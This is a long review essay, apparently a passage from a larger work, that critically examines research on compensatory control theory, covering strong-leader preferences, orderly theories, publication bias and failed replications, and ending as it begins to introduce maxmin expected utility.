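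In two experiments, participants imagined moving to a country called Bimboola, where they would earn 40,000 coins a year. The rich earned 77,000 and the poor 3,000 in the unequal version, compared with 50,000 and 30,000 in the more equal one. Participants chose a house, a car and a holiday from a list that was the same in both versions, and they could also see what the other groups could afford. In the unequal version, the rich had mansions and sports cars, while the poor had run-down houses and no holidays.

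Among 96 students, those in the unequal version wanted a strong leader more (5.28 out of 7 against 4.49, *d* = 0.80). Sprong and colleagues then preregistered a repeat of the experiment with 296 Americans, enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect half that size. The difference was larger (4.61 against 3.14, *d* = 1.10). Effects usually shrink in larger repetitions, so this one is unusually reliable.

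It is much less clear that the effect has to do with control or uncertainty. Participants had the same income and choices in both versions, nobody's future was in doubt, and they knew exactly what everyone earned. The difference was that the poor were destitute in one country. One question was whether Bimboola needs a strong leader "who wants to change the status quo", and anyone who thinks people shouldn't live on 3,000 coins when others have 77,000 has a good reason to say yes.

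Anomie is also hard to separate from ordinary criticism of the government, since half the items on the scale cover matters such as whether the government is legitimate and its laws are effective. Participants in the unequal version scored about one point higher on anomie in the first experiment and two points higher in the second, and those who scored higher wanted a strong leader more. But Sprong and colleagues randomly assigned inequality, not anomie, so a general feeling that Bimboola is badly run could explain both the anomie scores and the wish for a strong leader.

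### What an unemployed voter might want

An unemployed welder could vote for a strongman for several reasons. The candidate may have promised to reopen the steelworks. She may think only a bully can push a jobs programme through a divided parliament. She may be furious with the people who ran the country while she lost her job, and want to shock them. Or she may be compensating for a loss of control, in which case a strong leader makes the world feel orderly again, whether or not he gets her back to work.

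All four would make unemployment and support for dominant leaders rise together. They differ in what else they predict:

| Her reason | Would a mild candidate with a better jobs plan win her over? | Would she back a forceful president who was in office when she lost her job? | Would more order in an unrelated part of her life weaken her wish for a strong leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He promises jobs | Yes | Only with a believable new promise | No |
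| Force gets things done | Only if the plan looked likely to pass | Only if he seemed effective | No |
| Anger at those in charge | Probably not | No | No |
| Compensation | Only if the candidate also seemed in command | Yes, if he seemed to keep order | Yes |

The last column gives the most distinctive test, because the theory claims that one source of order can replace another. Researchers could follow people who have lost their jobs and see whether those who gain another source of order, such as a close-knit church, want a strong leader less while still out of work. Random assignment would be better still, but it would require a stronger intervention than reading a passage about how trees grow their leaves, which had no effect on thousands of people in the replication by Klein and colleagues.

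A survey of 413 people in Spain comes closer to the welder's situation. In *Dangerous Worldview and Perceived Sociopolitical Control*, Torres-Vega, Ruiz and Moya (2021) report that people who felt they had little influence over politics held more authoritarian attitudes. Compensation could explain this, but so could the fact that people who believe their vote changes nothing give up less by handing power to one man. The survey doesn't separate these two reasons.

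Some explanations don't depend on the voter's present troubles. *Childhood harshness induces long-lasting preference for authoritarian leaders* links a harsh early childhood to political preferences in adult life. People who grow up poor often stay in poor places, so a preference formed at age five could show up decades later as a link between local unemployment and support for dominant leaders. Zhu and Yan (2025), in *From reading to following*, take an evolutionary view, in which people have inherited rules of thumb for choosing leaders who suit their surroundings. In a dangerous place, following a fighter may have helped people survive.

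### War, terror and the pandemic

Danger can lead people to rally behind whoever is in office or to prefer dominant leaders, and the two effects are easy to confuse. George W. Bush's approval soared after the attacks of September 2001, but this alone doesn't show that Americans had come to prefer dominant presidents. A preference for dominance should help a forceful challenger against a mild incumbent, whereas a rally should help the incumbent.

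Experiments with faces avoid the problem because nobody in them holds office. PsyPost's *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures with conservatives most affected* describes a study in 25 countries in which people who imagined a war or international conflict were more likely to prefer dominant-looking leaders. They weren't rallying behind an incumbent, but a war is also when a fighter would be most useful, so their preference is weak evidence that they were making up for lost control.

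Evidence from real attacks is less consistent. A study of leaders' approval in 44 countries from 1975 to 2017 reported that after a major transnational terror attack, approval of women leaders fell by 4.3 percentage points compared with that of men, which might suggest that voters under threat want a stereotypically tough leader. Jetter and Stockley re-examined the study and found that the result appeared only when the analysis included a set of five control variables. In the survey analysed by Jiménez and colleagues, people who worried about war were more favourable to a leader who ignores parliament, while people who worried about terrorism were less favourable.

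Kakkar and Sivanathan expected their effect to extend to war and terrorism, but not to random events such as earthquakes, which nobody can foresee or manage. This limit is strange for an explanation based on compensatory control because, in that theory, randomness is what makes people look for order.

The coronavirus pandemic took control away from almost everyone. Dilling and Sorrentino proposed that this loss contributed to a rise in xenophobic and antisemitic attitudes in Germany, because people tried to regain control by submitting to authority, becoming aggressive towards outsiders and believing in conspiracies. Their hypothesis concerns prejudice more than the choice of leaders, and the fear, grief and lost income that a pandemic brings could also have contributed to the rise. Governments also often took control away themselves. A café owner whose business the government closed might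 want a strong leader to restore order, or might decide that leaders already have too much power.

During the pandemic, some voters also rewarded leaders without a dominant style. In October 2020 New Zealand's Labour Party won an outright majority under Jacinda Ardern, a prime minister known for her warmth, and less than a month later Donald Trump lost the American presidency. Two elections can't settle the matter, and New Zealand had far fewer deaths than the United States. But both results are easier to explain if voters judged their governments by how well they had coped than if voters wanted a dominant leader whenever life became uncertain.

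More recent theory gives the feeling of control a smaller role. Rigoli (2026), in *A Causal Map Framework to Explain Support for Strong Leaders in Politics*, explains this support through threat, unity and the drawbacks of a strong leader. A voter can accept those drawbacks because a threat seems worse, then change her mind when the threat passes, without ever having felt that the world was random.

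## Uncertainty and the appeal of simple theories and ideologies

A strong leader is one possible source of order, and a theory may be another. Rutjens, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2010), in *Deus or Darwin*, tested whether an idea can meet the need for order even if it puts nobody in charge. Their 140 undergraduates, few of them religious, did the recall task with an unpleasant event, then gave three reasons why the future is controllable or, in the threatened group, uncontrollable. Each student read short summaries of two of the following accounts and chose the one that better explained the origin of life:

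- Random evolution, in which chance largely decides how life develops.
- Intelligent design, in which a higher power designed the world and controls it.
- Orderly evolution, based on the work of the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, in which life would turn out much the same if it evolved again.

Without the threat, about 95 per cent of students preferred random evolution to either rival. After the threat, more students chose the rival. The threat made no significant difference when both options were orderly (*p* = .63). *Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012), the doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, concludes that people who lose control want order and don't mind whether it comes from God or from biology.

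Very few people produced this result. The thesis reports percentages and test statistics, and only one plausible set of counts fits them:

| Choice | Without threat | After threat | Reported *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent design over random evolution | 1 of 25 | 7 of 33 | just under .06 |
| Orderly evolution over random evolution | 1 of 20 | 8 of 24 | .02 |

An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives *p*-values of about .12 and .03. The evidence on intelligent design is therefore weak, although the article's abstract reports the shift without qualification. Only 38 students chose between design and orderly evolution, too few to establish that the threat has no effect on that choice.

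The experiment has two strengths. The threatened students had just argued that the future is uncontrollable, which should have made a theory based on chance sound more plausible, yet they liked it less. They also reported less control over their lives than the other students did (4.68 against 5.30 out of 7), whereas felt control didn't fall in the registered replication on belief in God. But there was no neutral group, so recalling a time when they had control may have made the other students more tolerant of chance.

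The summary of Darwin's theory was also misleading, because it described natural selection as generally random. Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, but selection consistently favours traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. Both groups read the same summary, so the error can't explain the difference between them, but it does mean the students were judging a poor description of evolution.

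Reminding people of a different threat, their own death, has produced similar results. In four studies reported in *Death and Science*, Tracy, Hart and Martens (2011) found that such reminders made people more accepting of intelligent design, less accepting of evolution, or both. The effect reversed among natural science students, and among people who had learned that a naturalistic view of the world can give life meaning. Nobody controls death, so compensatory control theory could explain the main result, but the reversals suggest that people wanted meaning more than order. The effects of death reminders are also in doubt, because *Many Labs 4* (2022) repeated a standard experiment of this kind in many laboratories and found no effect.

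### Theories in stages

In the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stage theory of grief, denial gives way to anger, then bargaining, depression and finally acceptance. A continuum theory would describe grief as a gradual change with no clear steps. *Steps, stages, and structure* (Rutjens, Noordewier and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments on how people choose between stage and continuum theories.

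In the first experiment, participants rated stage theories as more orderly and predictable than continuum theories, but less credible. In the other four, a threat made stage theories more appealing, whether the subject was grief, Alzheimer's disease or moral development. According to In-Mind, three of these four experiments threatened personal control and one reminded people of randomness.

The experiment on Alzheimer's disease is the most revealing because the theory that set out definite stages described steady decline. Threatened participants preferred it to a theory with a less certain course that left more room for hope, although a wish for comfort would predict the opposite. A daughter caring for a sick father might want to know what is coming so that she can arrange help, but someone choosing between two theories in a laboratory wouldn't have that reason.

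In one of the experiments on moral development, seeing illusory patterns statistically accounted for the threat's effect on theory preference. Rutjens and colleagues took this as a sign that the threat made people look for order. This would fill a gap in the 2008 research on patterns, but van Elk and Lodder's null results make it doubtful that threats increase illusory pattern perception.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either the evolution experiment or the stage-theory experiments. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* lists the preference for stages among the findings that support compensatory control theory, before describing the failed replication on God. One group of researchers produced the results on both kinds of theory, so an independent replication would add more than another variation by the same group.

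Rutjens also applied the theory to belief in progress. Participants who lacked control disagreed more with an essay that called human progress an illusion. Other participants who lacked control were more willing to invest in fields such as stem cell research and nanotechnology. In a field study, airline passengers defended progress more than a comparison group did, though the two groups may have differed in many ways besides control.

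In further experiments, reading that science was advancing quickly made the world seem more orderly and left people less motivated to take matters into their own hands. Reading doubts about scientific progress had the opposite effect. If belief in progress does provide a sense of order, that sense doesn't have to depend on things staying as they are, because someone who believes in progress expects them to change for the better.

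### Seizing and freezing

People may also accept a simple account because they want to stop thinking about the question. In *Motivated closing of the mind*, the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster (1996) call this motive the need for closure, meaning the wish for a definite answer and discomfort with having none. They propose that a person first *seizes* on an early answer that seems to settle the matter, then *freezes* on it and gives little weight to later information.

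In *Motivated resistance and openness to persuasion*, Kruglanski, Webster and Klem (1993) found that the effect of needing closure depends on whether a person has already formed an opinion. Participants discussed a legal case with a partner, some of them next to a noisy printer, which was meant to increase their need for closure. The noise made participants harder to persuade if they already had enough information to form an opinion, and easier to persuade if they didn't.

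Noise and time pressure raise the need for closure because they make it harder to keep thinking. Some people also have a stronger need for closure in general, which Webster and Kruglanski measure with a questionnaire about liking order and predictability, making decisions quickly, disliking ambiguity and being unwilling to consider other views.

Need for closure and low control can easily occur separately. A surgeon with ten minutes to choose between two operations badly needs an answer, but the choice is hers. A passenger on a stopped train can't make it move, but may not care why it stopped.

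The two motives also predict different choices. People who need closure should favour the first acceptable theory they meet, even if it gives chance a large role, while people compensating for lost control should favour the more orderly theory, even if they meet it last. An experiment could separate the motives by varying the order in which people read the theories. Questionnaires are less useful for this because the one on need for closure includes direct questions about liking order.

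### Does threat make people conservative?

If uncertainty makes people want firm answers, it may also affect their politics. Jost, Glaser and colleagues (2003), in *Political conservatism as motivated social cognition*, argued that conservatism consists mainly of resisting change and accepting inequality, and that both help people cope with uncertainty and threat. They pooled 88 samples from 12 countries. Conservatism correlated at .26 with needs for order, structure and closure, and at .18 with fear of threat and loss.

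Most of this evidence links people's traits to their opinions, so it can't show that a threat moves anyone to the right. Later meta-analyses tested this more directly by including studies of what happens after a threat. *To change, but not to preserve!* summarises them as supporting a conservative shift, but also as finding that liberal norms and group values can override it. In some circumstances people became more liberal after a threat.

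Mark Brandt and colleagues (2021) tested the link more broadly in *The association between threat and politics depends on the type of threat, the political domain, and the country*. They used World Values Survey answers from 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories to examine how six kinds of threat related to several kinds of political belief. Worries about violence tended to go with right-wing views on cultural matters, and economic worries with left-wing views on the economy, though both patterns had exceptions. The links also differed between countries, and few of the national characteristics tested could explain why.

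Practical interests can explain much of this. A man who expects to lose his job has reason to want generous unemployment benefits, and a man who expects to be robbed has reason to want more police, even if neither man generally likes order or tradition. The survey can't establish this explanation, because political views also affect what people worry about. But if every threat moved people to the right, Brandt and colleagues would not have found this pattern. They measured worries, not felt control, so their results count more directly against the claim that threats make people more conservative than against compensatory control theory.

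### Why a group might prefer change

Supporters of compensatory control theory expect people who lose control to resist social change as long as they can avoid it, because change is unpredictable. Group-based control theory predicts that they will instead follow the norms of groups that can act, so whether they support change depends on what the group wants.

People infer that someone is in control when that person has goals of their own, visibly acts on them and has an effect. In *To change, but not to preserve!*, Janine Stollberg, Immo Fritsche and Eva Jonas argue that a group trying to change things shows all three signs more clearly than a group defending the status quo, which may be acting out of habit and whose success leaves nothing visibly changed. They therefore predict that people under threat will follow a group norm more readily when it favours change.

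In the first experiment, 177 students at a German university wrote about two parts of their lives that made them feel either helpless or powerful. They then read three proposals on subjects such as student mobility. They read that 82 per cent of German students supported one proposal, while the other two had no clear majority. Some students read that all three proposals would change current practice, and others that all three would preserve it.

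The predicted effect did not appear (*p* = .70 for willingness to act, such as signing a petition). Students preferred proposals that preserved current practice, whether or not they had been reminded of feeling helpless. The predicted pattern emerged only among those who identified strongly with German students. After the reminder, these students were also less supportive of majority proposals to *preserve* current practice, the opposite of a retreat to the existing order. The researchers added identification in a secondary analysis, so they rightly treated the result as preliminary.

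They preregistered a second experiment, with 178 students, and sharpened the contrast between the proposals. If the majority's proposal was for change, the other two were for the status quo, and vice versa. This time the predicted interaction was significant for willingness to act (*p* = .033) and just missed significance for attitudes (*p* = .059). The table gives the threatened students' average willingness to act, on a seven-point scale.

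| What the majority supported | Proposals for change | Proposals for the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 4.51 | 3.89 |
| Status quo | 4.40 | 3.89 |

Stollberg and colleagues conclude that people under threat conform to norms that favour change but not to norms that favour the status quo. But the rows of the table are almost identical. Threatened students preferred change by about the same amount whether or not most German students supported it, so the results look more like a liking for change than conformity to a group. The design always set a majority proposal for change against minority proposals for the status quo, or the reverse, so a simple liking for change would produce the same interaction. Stollberg and colleagues suggest that students may have read the roughly 50 per cent support for the other proposals as a moderately strong norm, or hoped to make change the group's norm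 in future. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment did not test them.

The evidence that the threat caused the liking for change is also limited. Threatened students were more willing to act on a majority proposal for change than students who had written about feeling powerful (4.51 vs. 3.94), but the difference was not significant (*p* = .13), and there was no neutral group. The first result depended on identifying with German students, but this made no difference in the second experiment.

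Even so, neither experiment found the aversion to change that compensatory control theory predicts. A defender of the theory could reply that people avoid disorder rather than change as such, and that these changes were mild and orderly. A plan to let students move between universities doesn't make the world seem random. The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the idea that lost control makes people favor the existing order. Marxism, for example, offers a predictable history to people who want to overthrow their society. In its best-known form, it resembles a stage theory in which feudalism gives way to capitalism and capitalism to socialism.

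The theories also overlap in explaining why people under threat approve of hierarchies. Friesen and colleagues had attributed this to a wish for structure. *Agency through hierarchy?*, a 2023 article by Johannes Lautenbacher and Fritsche, gives a group-based account. If ranks help a group act, approving of them could be a way to regain control through the group.

### A drive to make sense of things

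People may like simple theories even when they haven't lost control of anything. Chater and Loewenstein (2016), in *The under-appreciated drive for sense-making*, propose that people have a drive to make sense of things, comparable to hunger. The brain makes sense of most things automatically, much as the body digests food, but when it lacks the information it needs, the drive makes people curious or uncomfortable until they find it. People also enjoy making sense of something for its own sake, particularly if it matters to them or had puzzled them.

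Their measure of sense is simplicity. A good explanation lets a person describe what she knows briefly, so its cost has two parts:

total cost = length of the explanation + length of the details still needed to recover the facts

The brain prefers the explanation with the lowest total when the description of the theory is added to the description of its exceptions. Suppose a widow is trying to understand her moods since her husband died. In invented numbers, a theory of five stages takes 10 units to describe and the weeks that don't fit it take another 25, for a total of 35. A more flexible theory takes 20 units and leaves 20 units of exceptions, for a total of 40, so the stage theory makes more sense to her. If her moods had been more erratic and the stage theory's exceptions had taken 40 units, its total would have been 50 and she would have done better with the flexible theory.

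Background knowledge also affects how hard a theory is to adopt. This could explain why secular students who weren't under threat overwhelmingly chose random evolution over intelligent design. The idea of a designer may fit badly with their other beliefs about nature, even though it sounds simple.

People also want their lives to go well, and this can conflict with wanting them to make sense. Chater and Loewenstein describe parents who learn that their son has been arrested for possessing drugs. The news is bad, but it explains his erratic moods. In their model, satisfaction after news depends on how good life seems, how much sense it makes, and whether each has just improved or worsened. A person may therefore feel some relief at a grim explanation, which would fit the appeal of a theory that Alzheimer's follows a predictable decline.

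Their model doesn't by itself predict that losing control will increase this appeal, but it could if we added that uncontrollable events are often puzzling and so leave people with more to explain. In the model, people can choose which information to look for but not how to interpret it, because interpretation is automatic. So someone who has lost control might read more about evolution, but she couldn't find intelligent design more convincing just because she needed order. Chater and Loewenstein concede that this separation may be too strict, since much psychological research suggests that motives affect even basic perception.

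An experiment could test the accounts against each other by separating lost control from puzzlement. Some participants would lose a game because a rule they fully understood took away their turns. Others would win through their own choices but could not work out why those choices succeeded. The taste for simple theories should grow in the first group if lost control causes it, and in the second if the drive to make sense of things does.

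## The pooled evidence and whether the experiments change felt control

Most experiments on compensatory control are too small to settle much on their own. Pooling them should help, because chance errors in different studies tend to cancel out. Mark Landau, Aaron Kay and Jennifer Whitson pooled 55 studies for their 2015 review, *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*. On average, people whose control had been reduced affirmed more nonspecific structure, with a correlation of .25.

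The review defines structure broadly, as simple, clear and consistent interpretations of the social or physical world, including pattern recognition and causal reasoning. Belief in God fits less easily, because the review treats reliance on an outside system as a different strategy. The average is therefore only a rough guide to the experiments on belief in God. The review also covers personal traits and situations that might strengthen or weaken the effect.

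### The reanalysis

The 2015 meta-analysis found no sign of publication bias. Three years later, Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder repeated the analysis in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* and found strong evidence of bias. According to Hoogeveen and colleagues, van Elk and Lodder reported that the original analysis had overestimated the standard errors, possibly because of a coding mistake. A standard error measures how far chance typically moves a study's result from the true value, so it is larger for small studies.

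This mistake matters because analysts look for missing studies by plotting each study's effect against its standard error. Small studies scatter widely but evenly around the average if journals publish everything, but sit mostly on the high side if the disappointing ones never appear. When the standard errors are too large, that lopsided scatter looks like chance.

With the mistake corrected, the average correlation was .26. Adjusting for publication bias reduced it to .186. The last column of the table shows roughly how many people each group would need for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result.

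| Estimate | *r* | *d* | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 meta-analysis | .25 | 0.52 | 60 |
| Reanalysis, before adjusting for publication bias | .26 | 0.54 | 55 |
| Reanalysis, after adjusting | .186 | 0.38 | 110 |

The adjustment doubles the number of people an experiment needs. None of the original experiments on God, patterns or hierarchy had 110 people per group.

### How selective publication inflates an average

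Five invented studies show how the inflation happens. They all test the same effect, and its true size is *d* = 0.20.

| Study | People per group | *d* needed for significance | *d* found | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.64 | 0.80 | Yes |
| B | 20 | 0.64 | −0.20 | No |
| C | 40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Yes |
| D | 40 | 0.45 | 0.00 | No |
| E | 80 | 0.31 | 0.10 | No |

The average of all five studies, weighted by size, is 0.20, which is the true effect. But if journals accept only significant results, a reader will see only A and C. Their weighted average is (20 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.50) / 60 = 0.60, three times the true effect.

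Nobody in this example cheated. Adding more published studies of the same size would make the average more precise but no closer to 0.20.

The smaller of the published studies found the larger effect, and corrections for publication bias use this kind of pattern to estimate what is missing. The estimate is uncertain even with 55 studies, because small studies can find larger effects for reasons other than publication bias. For example, a researcher with 20 participants might run a more intense experiment than one who recruits 400 people online.

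Researchers can also introduce bias before they submit to a journal, by choosing which results to report. Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues (2019) calculated the effect on internal meta-analyses, in which researchers pool their own studies. If selective reporting raises the false-positive rate of each study to just 8 per cent, the rate for ten pooled studies rises to 83 per cent. This happens because each study is slightly biased in the same direction, and pooling averages out chance but not the shared bias. Vosgerau and colleagues recommend internal meta-analysis only when researchers can show that they reported nothing selectively, for example by registering every study and the full list of studies in advance.

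Friesen's average of 0.41 for preference for hierarchy comes from an internal meta-analysis, which pools only his own experiments, so even a small bias in each experiment could distort the average.

### Why an average above zero settles so little

The corrected correlation of .186 is smaller than psychologists had thought, but still statistically significant (*p* < .0001). This does not necessarily mean that losing control makes people seek structure.

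Some bias may survive the correction, and a pooled result can be highly significant because the studies share a bias. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025), a post on a research methods blog, mentions a meta-analysis that suggested extrasensory perception is real, though few psychologists took this as proof of telepathy.

The other problem is that the average combines very different effects. An average *d* of 0.38 could mean that every effect is about 0.38, or that half of them are 0.76 and the other half are zero. Replication Index points out that experimental psychologists rarely repeat a procedure exactly, so a meta-analysis often pools studies of different effects, and the average is only the middle of a wide range. People who lose control might prefer orderly theories without seeing any more figures in static, and we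 can't tell from the average which of these effects, if either, is real.

Even strong pooled evidence can mislead. Hoogeveen and colleagues pooled the earlier experiments and found strong evidence that losing control raises belief in a controlling God, but their own much larger experiment failed to confirm this.

The corrected average is still some evidence that something in this literature is real, but much weaker evidence than its tiny *p*-value suggests.

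### What people remember when they recall having no control

Even an unbiased average would be hard to interpret if the experiments didn't change felt control. Many depend on the recall task. In a meta-analysis on conspiracy beliefs, 78 per cent of the studies used this task, according to PsyPost's *study suggests conspiracy theory beliefs are not used to compensate*.

In *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (2024), Marcin Bukowski and colleagues compared three versions of the recall task. Whitson and Galinsky let people recall any event, Kay and his co-authors asked for a pleasant one, and Rutjens and his co-authors asked for an unpleasant one.

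To find out what people write, two judges coded 627 students' memories from earlier experiments with the free version. Memories of lacking control were more negative than memories of having it, and more often mentioned feelings and involved failure. But 21 per cent of the memories of lacking control ended happily, and in 34 per cent the writer had tried to change the situation. For example, a student could follow the instructions by writing about losing her passport the day before a flight and then talking an official into replacing it by morning, and she may well finish the task feeling quite capable.

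The instructions in those experiments asked only about lacking control or being in control, and left out the words "any" and "complete" from the original instructions. Many participants in an earlier study had said that nobody ever has complete control or lacks it entirely.

The researchers also analysed 454 people's memories from an experiment at Leipzig University that compared the free version with the pleasant one. People who recalled a pleasant event they hadn't controlled tended to describe a stroke of luck. Their stories showed that life is unpredictable, but gave little sign of whether the writer was competent.

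The most useful evidence comes from a preregistered experiment with 506 Polish adults. Some did one of the three recall tasks, and a baseline group described the last time they walked a familiar route. Afterwards they rated statements such as "I have control over my own life". The table compares people who recalled lacking control with people who recalled having it.

| Event requested | Less control over the event? | Less control over life in general? | Other effects of recalling a lack of control |
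|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Yes | Yes | More negative and less positive feelings, more fatigue |
| Unpleasant | Yes | Yes | More negative feelings, clearer memories |
| Pleasant | Yes | No | No difference in feelings or fatigue |

Only the free version and the unpleasant version changed felt control over life in general, which is the kind of control the theory is about. Both also changed people's feelings. Mood fell by about half a standard deviation among people who freely recalled a lack of control.

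In the unpleasant version, people may also have rated their control over life to match what they had just written, since one group had argued that the future is uncontrollable and the other that they were in charge of it. This could also explain the drop in felt control in Rutjens and colleagues' experiment on evolution, which used the same procedure.

Bukowski and colleagues also excluded 118 of the 641 people who completed the survey, because those people couldn't recall an event. Exclusions were relatively common among people asked to recall an unpleasant event that they had fully controlled, perhaps because such events are hard to think of. If people who can think of one differ from people who can't, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike.

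Social psychologists often skip such checks. Bukowski and colleagues cite a review of 348 experimental manipulations published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which also published the 2008 experiments on God. For 48 per cent of these manipulations, the researchers' only evidence that the manipulation worked was that it looked plausible.

### When a null result counts against the theory

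A task that doesn't lower felt control can't produce good evidence for or against the theory, as the replication on belief in God showed. That problem clearly applies to recalling pleasant memories, which left general felt control unchanged in the Polish experiment too. The main evidence that recalling them does lower felt control comes from the pilot study for the 2008 experiment.

Free recall did lower felt control, both in the Polish experiment and in the first online experiment by Stojanov and colleagues. Their null result on conspiracy beliefs therefore counts against the theory, at least for mild losses of control that last a few minutes.

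Van Elk and Lodder found no effect in seven experiments and suspected that recall tasks don't change felt control. The Polish results also make that explanation less likely, because most of the seven experiments used free or unpleasant memories, the two versions that worked in Poland. Others had participants read short scenarios or attempt unsolvable anagrams. The tasks may have worked less well on van Elk and Lodder's participants than on the Polish ones, but we can no longer assume that the tasks failed to change felt control.

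Distress might partly explain the positive results from free recall, which would fit the finding in *Lacking Control* that only bad circumstances increased illusory patterns. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Whitson, Galinsky and Kay found that pleasant uncertain emotions had as much effect as unpleasant ones.

Bukowski and colleagues defend the theory by distinguishing a sense that one's actions are ineffective from a sense that the world is unpredictable. Pleasant memories may make the world seem unpredictable, which could lead people to look for order in God, government or hierarchy. Unpleasant or freely chosen memories may make people feel ineffective, so that they try to restore their self-image by blaming others, favouring their own group or suspecting conspiracies. If so, a replication that swaps one version of the task for another could fail even though the original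 effect is real.

The distinction is sensible, but the best replications didn't make that swap. Hoogeveen and colleagues combined pleasant memories with belief in God, and Stojanov and colleagues combined free recall with conspiracy beliefs. On this account, both combinations should have worked, but neither did. The Polish experiment also didn't measure whether pleasant memories make the world seem less predictable.

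Measuring that would raise another problem, because the theory predicts that belief in an orderly world will first fall and then recover. The 2008 paper reported that people who had recalled a lack of control were more inclined to deny that chance rules their lives, whereas Noordewier and Rutjens expected their participants to see the world as less orderly after the same kind of task. Both could be right at different moments, but a researcher who doesn't say in advance which moment she is measuring can count either result as support for the theory.

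### People who need structure

The effect could also be weak on average but strong in some people, most obviously those with a high need for structure. Noordewier and Rutjens found in three studies, one of them with 296 people in Britain, that losing control bothers these people more.

In the first study, however, need for structure did not predict how orderly participants thought the world was. The theory is consistent with this, since two people may see the same amount of disorder while only one minds it. But the studies concern how people felt about losing control, not whether they sought order afterwards, so they can't show that the missing effect exists in people who need structure. In Friesen's experiment on hierarchy, the threat affected only people whose need for structure was low, which hints at the opposite.

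### Cultural differences

Gibbs and colleagues suggest in their 2023 review that culture affects whether losing control makes the world seem disorderly. It may also determine which remedy people choose, and whether they want to regain control for themselves or fit in with others.

In one study they cite, European Americans and Asian Americans were equally likely to play a scratch card for a shop discount, but the European Americans were much less likely to use a discount they had won, partly because they felt it interfered with their freedom to choose. This supports the idea that people differ in how much they mind losing a choice. But people who turn down a discount are defending their freedom, not looking for order.

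If the account is right, people who see themselves as independent of others should usually react most strongly to a loss of control. Alper and Sümer's experiment does not fit this prediction well, because a threat to these people's sense of control reduced their belief in a controlling God. They may have compensated in another way, such as by bolstering their own agency, but the experiment doesn't show that they did.

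Culture also can't easily explain the failed replications. Nearly all the earlier experiments on belief in God took place in North America, and the replication failed in the United States as well as in the Netherlands. The cultural explanation is more useful as a warning against assuming that even a solid Western result applies to the rest of the world.

### Giving people control

If losing control creates a need to compensate, giving people control should reduce that need. In 2023, Buchholz and colleagues applied this idea to victim sensitivity, the tendency to feel easily exploited. People with high victim sensitivity find it hard to trust others, and a reminder that they are in control might make trust feel less risky.

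Nuding and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a conceptual replication. FORRT's *Taking Back Control*, an entry in the same online catalogue that lists the failed replication on leaves, records that affirming control did not reduce the effect of victim sensitivity on trusting behaviour in either of their two studies. The changed methods could explain the result, and trust is quite different from a wish for order. This is a minor failure for the theory, but it shows that failures aren't limited to tasks that take control away.

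### Compared with the rest of social science

Replications fail in every branch of social science, so the fair comparison is with the usual failure rate. The best recent estimate comes from *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), in which Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues report the results of the project that Zwaan, Nosek and Errington helped to run. The researchers tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Their samples were large enough that the typical replication had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

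Counting each paper once, 49.3 per cent of the results replicated, meaning the new result was significant and in the same direction as the original. About 40 per cent of the replications found no significant effect, and nearly 10 per cent found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Other definitions of success gave rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent.

Compensatory control research has replicated less well than that so far, but it has been tested very few times. The two large replications that stayed closest to the original methods, on belief in God and on leaves, both failed. If each had an even chance of success, both would fail about one time in four, so these results don't show that the field is less reliable than neighbouring fields. Researchers may also have chosen to replicate these studies because they were famous or surprising, and surprising results are more likely to be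 wrong.

The project's median correlation fell from .25 in the original studies, the same as the average in the 2015 meta-analysis, to .10 in the replications. If compensatory control effects shrank as much, the true *d* would be about 0.20, and an experiment would need about 390 people per group to detect it reliably. The comparison is rough, because the project's median includes claims that failed completely, but it suggests that even 110 people per group may be too few.

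The table sets out the main findings. "Open" means that nobody is known to have repeated the study closely enough to decide.

| Original result | Direct replication | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a lack of control raises belief in a controlling God (2008) | Hoogeveen and colleagues, 829 people: no effect | Failed, but the task didn't lower felt control |
| Doubts about government raise belief in a controlling God, and the reverse (2010) | None known | Open, with small samples |
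| Losing control makes people see images in noise (2008) | No exact repeat; van Elk and Lodder and *Rationality and perception* found no such effect on related tasks | Doubtful |
| Losing control raises belief in conspiracies (2008) | Stojanov and colleagues, nearly the same instructions but different questions: no effect | Probably false for short writing tasks |
| Losing control makes hierarchy more appealing (2014) | None known from an independent laboratory | Open |
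| Reading about order in nature makes people readier to pursue goals (2014) | Klein and colleagues, 6,506 people: no effect | Failed |
| Losing control makes orderly theories more appealing (2010, 2013) | None known | Open, with thin evidence on evolution |
| Economic uncertainty lowers felt control and so raises support for dominant leaders (2017) | No known repeat of the experiment; other researchers have reanalysed the survey data | At most a tiny effect through felt control |
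| Inequality raises the wish for a strong leader (2019) | Preregistered repeat by the same researchers, 296 people: larger effect | Supported, but perhaps not an effect of lost control |
| Affirming control helps people who fear exploitation to trust others (2023) | Conceptual replication only: no effect in two studies | Doubtful |

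## What an ambiguity-averse agent would pay for information, predictability and power

Researchers who run experiments on people have to infer a motive from what participants see, believe or prefer. An agent that follows a known rule of choice is easier to study, because we can calculate what it would pay to know more, to face known odds or to change the odds in its favour. Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out the best-known such rule for ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal article 1989).

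### The maxmin rule

Maxmin expected utility rates each option by its lowest expected utility across all the probabilities that the agent considers possible. In symbols, the value of an option *f* is

*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)]

*C* is the set of probability distributions, *u* is the utility of each outcome, and E*ₚ* is the average under the distribution *P*. The agent chooses the option with the highest *V*. If *C* contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

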